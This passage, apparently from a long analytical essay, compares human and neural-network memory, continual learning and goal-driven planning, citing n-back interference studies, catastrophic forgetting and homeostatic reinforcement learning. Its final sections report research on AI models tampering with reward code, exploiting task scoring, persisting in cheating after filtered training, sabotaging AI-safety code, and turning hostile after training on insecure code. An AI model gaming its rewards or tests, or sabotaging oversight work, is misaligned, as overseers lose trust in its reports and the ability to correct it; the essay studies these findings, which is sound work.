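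These errors had two possible explanations. A transformer uses components called attention heads to draw information from earlier tokens, and a head might not focus sharply enough on the right position. Or it might find the right letter, but information about other letters might interfere with the decision.

When models missed a true match, their most important attention heads attended to something other than the target in only 7 to 16 per cent of cases. On lures, these heads usually attended to the wrong position, as one would expect from heads that search for the same letter. But the models' internal activity still contained the information needed to reject the lure. In the 2-back task, a simple classifier trained on this activity identified 95 per cent of the lures that the model had wrongly accepted as matches.

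Gong then tested the two explanations by changing the models and measuring d′, the difference between the average responses to matches and non-matches, in units of how much responses vary. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. Sharpening the focus of the main heads raised d′ by only about 0.05. Weakening the information about which letters had appeared at other positions raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 comparisons. This second change raised the largest model's score on 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, above the 2.42 it scored on the easier 2-back task. This is strong evidence that interference causes most of the errors, at least in this task and in models of this size.

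Wang and Sun suggest that low resistance to interference is built into the transformer design. A further experiment by Gong is evidence against this, at least for n-back. Two-layer transformers trained only on this task did very well, with no decline up to 6-back. The design can therefore support the task, and larger models are probably weak at it because predicting text in pretraining rarely requires them to keep twenty near-identical items apart.

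### The same errors without the same strategies

People and models both confuse an item with its neighbours, often while still retaining the item itself. Gong notes that this fits theories that attribute the limits of human working memory to interference. But the resemblance is weaker evidence about planning than it may seem. Chunks, subgoals and simplified maps are ways of coping with a limit, and two systems can have the same limit when only one has learned to cope with it.

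Interference could still lead both people and networks to simplify, even though a network has every detail in its context window. If irrelevant details disrupt a model's decisions, the model will plan better by leaving them out, and training that rewards good plans will favour doing so.

Researchers could look for such simplification by giving a model the mazes that Ho and colleagues used. Finding all seven obstacles in the model's internal activity wouldn't prove that it planned with a complete map, because Gong found that models can contain information that barely affects their decisions. The researchers would have to alter the model's internal record of an obstacle and see whether its route changed.

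### Other reasons for a network to simplify

The width of a network's internal state may be one source of interference. A state of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 fully independent directions. Anthropic researchers showed in 2022 that small networks can represent more features than they have independent directions by letting the features overlap, but the features then interfere with one another. A wider state reduces this interference, which may be one reason larger models withstood more updates in Wang and Sun's tests.

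The computation required for attention puts less direct pressure on a network. Each token normally attends to itself and every earlier token, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. Developers pay for this computation, but the loss doesn't include it, so gradient descent doesn't act to reduce it. It shapes the network only when developers change the design. In most of Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, about five of every six layers can attend only to the last 1,024 tokens. Those layers can use older information only if earlier layers have carried it into more recent tokens.

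Summarising is the closest counterpart to the limit on human working memory. When a coding agent fills its context window, the software around it can have the model write a summary and continue from that. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across several context windows in this way. An agent that has to reduce 200,000 tokens to 2,000 can keep only 1 per cent, and what is worth keeping depends on the goal. Training that rewards finishing the task therefore favours summaries that keep what the rest of the plan needs. But this pressure acts only on long tasks, and between summaries the agent can still consult everything in its context window.

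The difference in memory should lower the estimate for a general planner only slightly, because most of that estimate comes from direct training pressures and from human text, which is full of subgoals and outlines. If the difference cuts c, the probability of a shared cause, from 0.3 to 0.2, the estimate for a model that can write out its reasoning falls from 0.72 to 0.71. The difference matters more for the form planning takes. A network that can work with every detail at once may produce good plans without the intermediate goals that engineers hope to find and change.

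## Learning throughout life and weights fixed after training

Someone who has planned the same journey ten times no longer has to plan it, because the early trips left lasting changes in their brain. A language model can hold a whole project in its context window, but working on the project doesn't change its weights, so the model is the same after the session as it was before. People therefore keep moving between working things out and relying on what they worked out earlier, while a deployed network has only the methods and answers it learned in training.

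### How the brain stores new experience

A system that stores many things in the same connections can damage old knowledge when it learns something new. For example, suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights are 1, so it correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). It then has to learn to output 0 for the input (1, 0). Training on the new example alone lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because x₂ is 0. The network is now right on the new example but outputs 1 for the old one. If training alternates between the two examples, the weights settle at 0 and 2, which are right for both.

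*An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* describes the same problem in a network that recognises speech. Teaching it a new word quickly would overwrite other words that depend on the same weights. People can pick up new words quickly without losing old ones, so the brain must learn them in some other way.

Complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995, explains this with two systems that learn at different speeds. The hippocampus records an experience immediately, using a sparse set of neurons that overlaps little with the sets for other experiences. Later, often during sleep, it replays the experience. Recordings from animals show that activity in its place-selective cells recurs faster during rest, as *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items*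 explains. Each replay slightly adjusts connections in the cortex. Replays of different experiences alternate, so the cortex can find connections that suit them all, as the small network did, and it gradually learns what they have in common.

Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, add that replay can give more weight to experiences that matter for current goals. Consolidation can also be quick when a new memory fits something the person already knows, according to *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways*. Patients with semantic dementia, which damages the cortical system, can relearn words but have trouble applying them to new examples. The theory's explanation, as described in *Vocabulary relearning in semantic dementia*, is that the cortex would normally extract the general meaning.

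The original theory doesn't explain why some memories depend on the hippocampus for life. *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (Sun, Advani and colleagues, 2023) offers a possible reason. In its model, a "notebook" network stores 100 examples and replays them to a "student" network. Each example follows a rule, and the amount of random noise added to it varies between simulations. Without noise, more replay always improved the student's answers to new cases. With moderate noise, the answers improved at first and then got worse, because the student began to learn the noise. With very strong noise, any replay could make the answers worse. Sun and colleagues therefore propose that the brain consolidates a memory only as far as this helps with future cases.

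### From planning to habit

*The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* points out that consolidation involves more than the hippocampus and cortex. Habits, for example, depend heavily on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Psychologists tell a habit from a planned action by changing the value of the action's outcome and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

In 1982, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Some rats earned 100 pellets and others 500. He then paired the pellets with a drug that made the rats ill, so they no longer wanted the pellets. When the lever became available again, the rats with less practice pressed it less, but those with more practice kept pressing. This shift to habit is harder to produce in human experiments. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create habits in people through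 extra training, though most drivers have at some point set off for an old workplace by mistake.

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain uses either planning or stored action values, depending on which it estimates to be more reliable. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so the brain would rely on it at first, switch to stored values after enough practice, and return to planning when circumstances change. Hippocampal replay may help the brain switch from planning to stored values. In Dyna, an algorithm that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, an agent simulates actions using a model of its world and updates its stored values from the results. It can then choose a good action without running a simulation. Some neuroscientists think that replay has a similar effect.

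Suppose planning a task takes 100 units of effort and doing it from habit takes 1. Someone who plans it five times and then does it from habit 45 times uses 545 units. A system that can't save the result and plans all 50 times uses 5,000.

Engineers have also made networks turn the results of search into stored answers, but only during training. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, searched for better moves than its network suggested, trained the network to suggest those moves, and then searched again with the improved network. By the end of training, much of what the search had found was stored in the weights. Without any search, the network had a chess-style rating of 3,055, close to that of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion two years earlier. With search, it reached 5,185.

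### What a deployed model can use instead

In-context learning is the closest thing a deployed model has to the hippocampus. It is fast and needs few examples, although details within one session can interfere with one another. In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) propose combining in-context learning with a long-term memory outside the model and occasional updates to the weights. They argue that memory outside a frozen model must either keep growing or discard details that may turn out to matter, and that a frozen model can't adapt to fundamental changes in its environment or its users' needs.

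Saved notes can carry facts from one session to the next, such as where a project keeps its data, but they are worse at carrying skills. Dwarkesh Patel compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then sending in a new student with written notes on what the last one did wrong. The comparison somewhat understates how useful notes can be to a language model, since the model may already have the skill and need only a reminder of when to use it. But notes can't supply an ability that the model lacks and can't work out from instructions.

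Periodic retraining changes the weights, but developers decide when to retrain and what data to include, so a model doesn't learn from a particular user's corrections as an employee would.

Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. The nearest product he mentioned was Tab, a specialised model that the coding-assistant company Cursor updates several times a day. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, May 2026) still described the major platforms as serving models without ever updating weights for individual users.

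Some researchers expected this to change quickly. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. It also quotes the computer scientist Bing Liu, who thinks a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data and work out what problem it was trying to solve, neither of which anyone had demonstrated.

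### Why developers can't simply continue training

Training a network on new material can quickly destroy what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, measured this by training a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 100 short passages, one after another. Before training, the model correctly answered 28.2 per cent of questions about the passages without seeing them. Immediately after training on each passage, it correctly answered only 13.7 per cent of the questions about that passage. By the end, it correctly answered 1.3 per cent of the questions about earlier passages, which was worse than before it had been trained on them.

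*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that some of the forgetting after further training is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. Keeping the lowest layers fixed prevents much of this forgetting.

Besides forgetting old things, a network can become worse at learning new ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on thousands of tasks. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. Each task had 1,200 training pictures, and the tasks didn't get harder. The networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th, they did little or no better than a linear network, which lacks the hidden layers that let networks learn complicated patterns.

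In another experiment, they gave a network five more types of picture at a time, up to 100, while continuing to train it on the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same types, but by 100 types it was 5 per cent less accurate. The decline was worse in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant got better at walking for about 3 million time steps, then its performance collapsed. After 20 million, it failed every attempt, although nothing in its environment had changed. Most of the network's units had become inactive.

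### Keeping the ability to learn

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few of the least useful units during training. It estimates a unit's usefulness by multiplying its activity by the total size of its outgoing weights and averaging this over time. A reset unit gets new random incoming weights, but its outgoing weights start at zero so that the new incoming weights don't affect the output at first. In the experiment with 100 types of picture, the method reset about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates, and the network kept its ability to learn. Weight decay also helped in many cases.

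These results show that, with a small change, gradient descent can keep a network learning for much longer. But Dohare and colleagues didn't test large language models, for which such a study would have been too expensive. Preserving the ability to learn also doesn't by itself prevent forgetting.

Hou and colleagues describe a method for training language models on new text that raises the learning rate again and mixes in a small share of the original text. Models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learned the new text this way and performed almost as well as before on the old text. The method resembles interleaved replay in the brain, but it works in large batches and requires access to the old data.

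Wang and colleagues trained a model to learn a stream of text without retraining on earlier passages. For each passage, the model chooses which of its own layers to update, and training rewards choices that help it learn the passage while keeping earlier ones. The model correctly answered 35.4 per cent of questions immediately after learning a passage, and 20.5 per cent of questions about earlier passages at the end. This is far better than ordinary sequential training, but the final score is still below the 28.2 per cent the model achieved before learning any passages. Always updating the last ten layers did almost as well on earlier passages, at 20.1 per cent, so the model's choices contributed little to retention.

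Dennis and colleagues tested an artificial version of sleep. They took ten long conversations about software projects and had a second model extract the facts worth remembering and write about 20 short practice conversations for each. They then trained a small set of added weights on these practice conversations. With no notes or transcript, the trained model answered 80.4 per cent of questions about the original conversation. The untrained model answered 11.8 per cent without the transcript and 90.1 per cent with it.

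With the alternative, the repeated summarising that coding agents rely on, the model answered only 36.8 per cent of the questions after three rounds. The trained version did better on facts, preferences and corrections of mistakes. This is good evidence that weights can hold a project's history better than repeated summaries. But the researchers trained each set of added weights on the facts from all the rounds together, so the result isn't yet evidence of learning night after night. The second model was also stronger, so the system relied on outside help to decide what to remember.

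### Different changes need different learning

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares eight methods under four kinds of change. Two methods leave the weights unchanged and rewrite the model's instructions. Others train on correct answers, use reinforcement learning, or compress text into a small set of adjustable numbers. Another, self-distillation, trains the model on new material while keeping its answers close to those of its previous version.

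| What changes | Best result | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The task, in a series of three unrelated ones | Self-distillation ended at or above the starting score on all three | One instruction-rewriting method gained almost 40% on the second task, then lost nearly all of it |
| Some facts, while others stay the same | Reinforcement learning gained 1.6 points on average without damaging unchanged facts | Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
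| A noisy trend in how company reports relate to share prices | Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years | Reinforcement learning became less accurate |
| A web application that the model itself has altered | Revised instructions raised success on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5% | Success fell close to zero on ten-step tasks |

Rewriting the instructions gave the highest score on changed facts but damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged ones. Self-distillation worked well for adding knowledge but poorly for replacing it, because it keeps a model close to what it learned before, even when that is out of date. No method did well under every kind of change. Most experiments used one 8-billion-weight model without written reasoning, so the ranking might differ for larger models. The pattern still fits Kumaran and colleagues' claim that an intelligent agent needs more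 than one learning system.

### Whether fixed weights favour a planner

Gradient descent lowers the loss on the current data, and developers freeze the weights afterwards, so the freeze can't affect which weights training finds. Freezing alone therefore doesn't favour a general planner, even though a network that can't learn later needs to already have a method for whatever comes up, or a large store of answers, even though nothing the network meets in use can overwrite them.

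The weights are also fixed during each attempt in training, and this matters more. A network has to solve an unfamiliar problem with its current weights, so training favours methods that work within a single attempt, including in-context learning. In use, a model that can't store what it has worked out in its weights has to work out the same unfamiliar task again in every session. This makes a general procedure more useful, and developers who compare models on unfamiliar tasks will tend to keep the ones that have such a procedure. This selection comes from the developers' choices, not from the loss.

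Repetition in training, by contrast, can make a planner less likely. Practice turned the rats' lever-pressing into a habit, and repeated training on the same problems can likewise replace a general method with stored answers. Raventós and colleagues found this in transformers trained on too few tasks. A person with settled habits still practises planning when new problems come up, but a network that loses its planner before deployment can't rebuild it in use. If this lowers q, the probability that networks will have a planner given a shared cause, from 0.8 to 0.7, the estimate for a model that can write out its reasoning falls from 0.71 to 0.69.

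### Changing goals after training

Habits complicate Wentworth's proposal to give a network's planner a new goal. Adams's well-practised rats kept working for pellets they no longer wanted, and a network's stored shortcuts might similarly keep serving its old goal after engineers redirected its planner. A driver who changes jobs may set off towards the old workplace a few times before a new habit forms, but a network with fixed weights would keep making the same mistake in every session until someone retrained or reminded it.

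Learning can also change what people want. Someone may take a job for the money and, after some years, care more about the work itself. A frozen model can adopt a different goal when its instructions change, but it starts each session with the same dispositions. Gradual changes in human goals are therefore weak evidence about frozen networks, but better evidence about networks that keep learning during use.

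The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a network that keeps learning after deployment. A coding assistant refuses some requests that could help an attacker, and its users object. Most of them have legitimate reasons, so an assistant that learns from user satisfaction gradually refuses less, though nobody intended to weaken it. The same weights hold its abilities and its safety training, so learning in use can change both. If engineers connected a model's planner to the right goal, the connection would stay in place while the weights were frozen, but they would have to keep checking it if the model kept learning.

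## Many drives and a single training loss

Someone who was looking for lunch an hour ago may now be using the same knowledge of the town to find a quiet place to work. Animals have to reuse knowledge this way too, because one that could only find food would soon die of thirst. A network's training loss, by contrast, usually measures the same thing at every step. If people can plan for almost any goal because their bodies kept giving them new ones, networks may lack that cause of flexible planning.

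### Reward as the reduction of a need

A drive is an inborn signal, such as hunger, that grows as a bodily variable moves away from its set point. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, express this mathematically. If hᵢ is the current level of a variable such as water or blood sugar, and hᵢ* is its set point, the total drive is

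D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The drive measures how far the body is from its ideal state. When n and m are both 2, it is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the shortfall. The table gives the reward in five bodily states for the same drink, which supplies two units of water.

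| Short of water by | Short of food by | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 18.4 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The drink is worth most to an animal that is very thirsty and not hungry. Hunger lowers the drink's value, which fits experiments where one strong need suppresses behaviour that serves another. Once an animal has had enough water, drinking more makes it worse off.

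Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points, if it gives less weight to later rewards. Without that discount, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal whose drive was the same at the end of a week as at the start would then receive zero total reward, whether it had been comfortable all week or had nearly died.

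### One map for food and water

An animal whose needs shift has a reason to keep what it knows separate from what it wants. Suppose it lives among 100 places and has four needs, each with ten levels. A table of the best move for every combination would take 100 × 10⁴, or a million, entries. A map of what each place offers and which places adjoin it takes only 100 entries, and the animal can use it with a single route-finding procedure for all four needs. If a spring dries up, the animal has to correct one entry in the map but many in the table.

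Keramati and Gutkin's theory allows for both stored action values and planning. Only planning keeps knowledge separate from goals, because the animal predicts what each action will bring and then calculates what that would be worth to it now. Experimenters can tell the two methods apart by giving an animal a need it has never felt before, for which it can't have stored any action values.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

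*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports such a test with 12 rats. A metal lever appeared in the cage, and then a tube delivered a solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

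The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, they presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. When their sodium levels had returned to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever.

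If the rats had stored only that the lever was bad, a lack of sodium would have given them no reason to approach it. They must have remembered that it predicted saltiness. Robinson and Berridge explain the result using the model from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which adds log κ, a term for the current bodily state, to the learned value. In the normal state κ is 1, so the term is zero. If the lever's learned value is −2 and the lack of sodium raises κ to 20, the total becomes about +1.

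This is good evidence that a rat's knowledge of what a cue predicts is separate from how much it wants the outcome. It is much weaker evidence of planning, because the rats only approached an object in front of them. Robinson and Berridge also cite earlier studies in which rats short of sodium did not repeat an action that had once brought them salt until they had tasted salt again while deprived. The appetite for salt is also inborn, so the rats' ability to switch to that goal does not show that they could take on goals with no inborn basis, as Benito could.

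### A separate learner for each need

An animal could also handle several needs with a separate set of habits for each one. In the example with 100 places, that would take 4,000 entries (100 × 10 × 4). This is more than the map takes but far fewer than a million, and it requires no planner. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared this design with a single learner for all the needs.

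Their simulated agents lived on a grid with a different resource concentrated around each corner. Each agent had four internal levels, one for each resource, which started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. An agent at its set points would run out of a resource after 1,250 steps without it. The single-learner agent used one network, with a reward based on all four needs. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each with a reward based on one need, and the same total number of weights, about 1.09 million. Each of the four networks scored every possible move, and the agent chose the move with the highest total. If the food network scores north 3 and east 2, and the water network scores them 0 and 2, the agent goes east.

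Over 30,000 steps, the modular agent reached stable levels sooner than the single learner. The single learner did better the longer it spent making partly random moves at the start, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent needed almost no such period, and without one it did at least as well as the best single learners. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also makes the agent explore in ways that help with the others, since a trip for water exposes the food network to places it wouldn't have led the agent to.

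Halfway through, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single learner didn't clearly recover. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers combined the needs. They used n = 4 and m = 2, so a level stuck 15 units above its set point produces a drive of 225 by itself. Making up a one-unit shortage of water normally earns a reward of 1. With the fourth level stuck, it only lowers the total drive from 225.0022 to 225, so the reward is about 450 times smaller. The single learner therefore lost nearly all its reward for meeting the other needs, while the rewards of the modular agent's separate networks stayed the same.

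A larger study by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found similar advantages in several environments. The modular agents also coped better as the number of needs grew.

These results weaken the argument from shifting drives to a general planner. The successful agents had no shared map, so each network had to learn the grid's layout for itself. But the design requires a new learner for every new goal, which is practical for four needs but not for everything an employer might ask of Benito.

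*CURIOUS* (2018) describes the alternative, a single network that receives its current goal as an input. Such a network can reuse what it has learned for one goal when working on a similar one, but it is more prone to forgetting than separate networks are. Networks that follow instructions are closer to this design than to the modular one.

### What a loss does to a network

An animal feels its hunger and can act on it, but a network normally receives no signal of its loss while it is running. The training program calculates the loss outside the network. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that people therefore shouldn't assume that a trained system wants reward.

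A very small network illustrates his point. Suppose it turns left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), where w is its only weight. At w = 0, the probability is 50 per cent. The network turns left and earns a reward of 1, and a standard training rule raises w by the reward times the probability of turning right, which is 0.5. The network now turns left 62 per cent of the time. After enough repetitions, it will almost always turn left. If someone then moves the reward to the right and stops training, the network will keep turning left, because training changed its weight without giving it any representation of the reward.

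The same thing can happen in much larger networks. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made this failure much less common. The agents had learned a goal that matched the reward in training, and only training on varied levels could correct it.

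Pope, who traces human values to learning guided by inborn reward circuitry, similarly argues that people don't usually value the activity of that circuitry above everything else. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed someone they loved.

### When a system does pursue reward

Turner's argument rules out assuming that a system trained with reward will pursue reward, but training can still produce one that does. Some systems are designed to pursue it. For example, MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns to predict rewards and searches for moves that lead to high ones.

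Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, argued in 2022 that ordinary training could have a similar result once a model understands how people evaluate it. If raters sometimes prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, a model that aims at accuracy loses reward in those cases, so training favours a model that aims at high ratings. Turner replies to arguments of this kind that training can strengthen only the thoughts a model has. If a model gets good results without thinking about reward, training will strengthen whatever it was thinking about instead.

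In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks it could cheat at, beginning with flattery. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model tampered with that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, although it had not been trained to do so. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with it in 100,000 attempts. Training can therefore lead a model to pursue reward, though this was very rare here.

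Cheating is more common in newer models. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research tasks. When METR asked it afterwards whether such behaviour was what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times. These results are consistent with o3 pursuing a high score, but also with it having learned a collection of tricks that worked in training.

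Another experiment from 2025 favours Turner's account of what training strengthens. Ariana Azarbal, Turner and others instructed a model to cheat on programming tasks, kept only the answers in which it didn't cheat, and trained it on those answers without the instruction. After this training, the model cheated more than before. Every answer in the training data was honest, but the reasoning behind them was still about how to pass the tests.

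### More than one loss

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model to imitate good answers, then to produce answers that people prefer, and increasingly to solve problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 first by imitation and then by reward, and then repeated both stages.

Even a single stage can combine several demands. OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in 2022, was an early model trained on human preferences. For its final stage, the developers maximised

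r − β log(π/π₀) + γ log π(text)

Here r is the predicted human rating of an answer, π is the probability the model gives the answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The second term penalises the model for drifting far from its earlier behaviour, and the third rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well. Adding these terms resembles adding up hunger and thirst, except that the developers fix the weights β and γ in advance, while an animal's needs change in importance from hour to hour.

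Pretraining also exposes a model to many goals, although its loss function never changes. A model can better predict a story about a prisoner and a guard if it works out what each wants and would do to get it. The same network has to continue the prisoner's plan in one paragraph and the guard's in the next. In 2022, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued that models infer the goals of writers and characters in this way.

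However, predicting a goal doesn't require having it. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of predicting what a drunk person will say, which doesn't require being drunk. This distinction matters a great deal for what a model will do when nobody has given it a character to play, but hardly at all for whether the model contains a planner. A procedure that works out what the prisoner would do is just as useful if the model doesn't want to escape.

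### Instructions as goals

Instructions are probably the closest counterpart in networks to shifting drives. A user can give a model the same contract and ask for a summary, a translation or a list of risks. The model's knowledge of contracts is useful for all three, but the right output is different each time. In training on instructions, the request changes from one example to the next, and the same weights have to work for all of them. Storing separate habits for each request would be even less practical than having a separate learner for each of Benito's jobs, because the number of possible requests is unlimited.

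In this respect, instructions favour a retargetable system more strongly than drives do. An animal has few inborn needs, and they change slowly. But a model can follow most instructions by producing a piece of text without much planning. For example, it can summarise a contract by following patterns from thousands of other summaries. The pressure to plan is greater when an instruction's goal takes many steps to reach, as in the coding tasks that developers now use for reinforcement learning.

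Instructions also differ from drives in how long they last. Thirst grows until the animal drinks, whereas an instruction is text near the start of a context that keeps getting longer. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues tested whether models acting as agents would keep to an instructed goal when exposed to competing goals. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for over 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some degree, and they drifted more as they became more likely to repeat patterns from earlier in the text. A habit can therefore displace an instructed goal within a single session, as it displaced the goals of Adams's well-practised rats.

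### The goals of trained models

An instruction can also change what a model learns from a reward. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had used made-up documents to teach a model about possible ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks from the company's training. As the model learned to cheat on these tasks, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

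They then repeated the training with an instruction that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward and the cheating were nearly the same in both cases, yet the models had very different dispositions. This is strong evidence that a reward by itself doesn't determine a model's goals. It is weaker evidence about how often such goals arise in practice, since the researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to discover.

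Jan Betley and colleagues reported a related effect in *Nature* in 2026. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The trained model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

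Some evidence suggests that larger models have more stable preferences. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes. The larger the model, the better a single ranking explained its choices. But Ariba Khan and colleagues found that the values models express can shift with minor changes in how a question is laid out. Even a model that answers consistently may not act on those answers when it has a task to do.

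Models' mistakes may be more informative. A system that steadily pursued the wrong goal would tend to make the same kind of mistake each time. In a 2026 paper, Alexander Hägele and colleagues gave models the same tasks repeatedly and separated the consistent part of their errors from the part that varied between attempts. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share that varied. This counts against the idea that a single fixed goal drives everything a model does, though a model with a fixed goal would also make varied mistakes on tasks that are too hard for it.

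Shifting goals seem a fairly good candidate for a shared cause, because instructions give networks shifting goals much as drives gave them to animals. The main reason for caution is that the modular agents coped with changing needs without a general planner. Suppose the drives raise c, the probability of a shared cause, from 0.2 to 0.3, and training on instructions raises p from 0.55 to 0.6 and q from 0.7 to 0.8. With k still at 0.3, the estimate for a model that can write out its reasoning rises from 0.69 to 0.74. Nearly all of this increase comes from how developers train networks, since the change in c adds less than 0.01.

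This also bears on Shah's question to Wentworth about which part of a system decides what to plan for. In animals, the drives decide much of this, and the brain circuits that sense bodily needs are partly separate from those that learn about the world. In a model that follows instructions, the current goal is in the text, while the tendency to adopt it is spread through the weights with everything else the model has learned. Anyone can change the goal by writing a new instruction, but changing the tendency takes further training. The experiments with cheating models suggest that developers can't tell from the reward alone what else that training will change.
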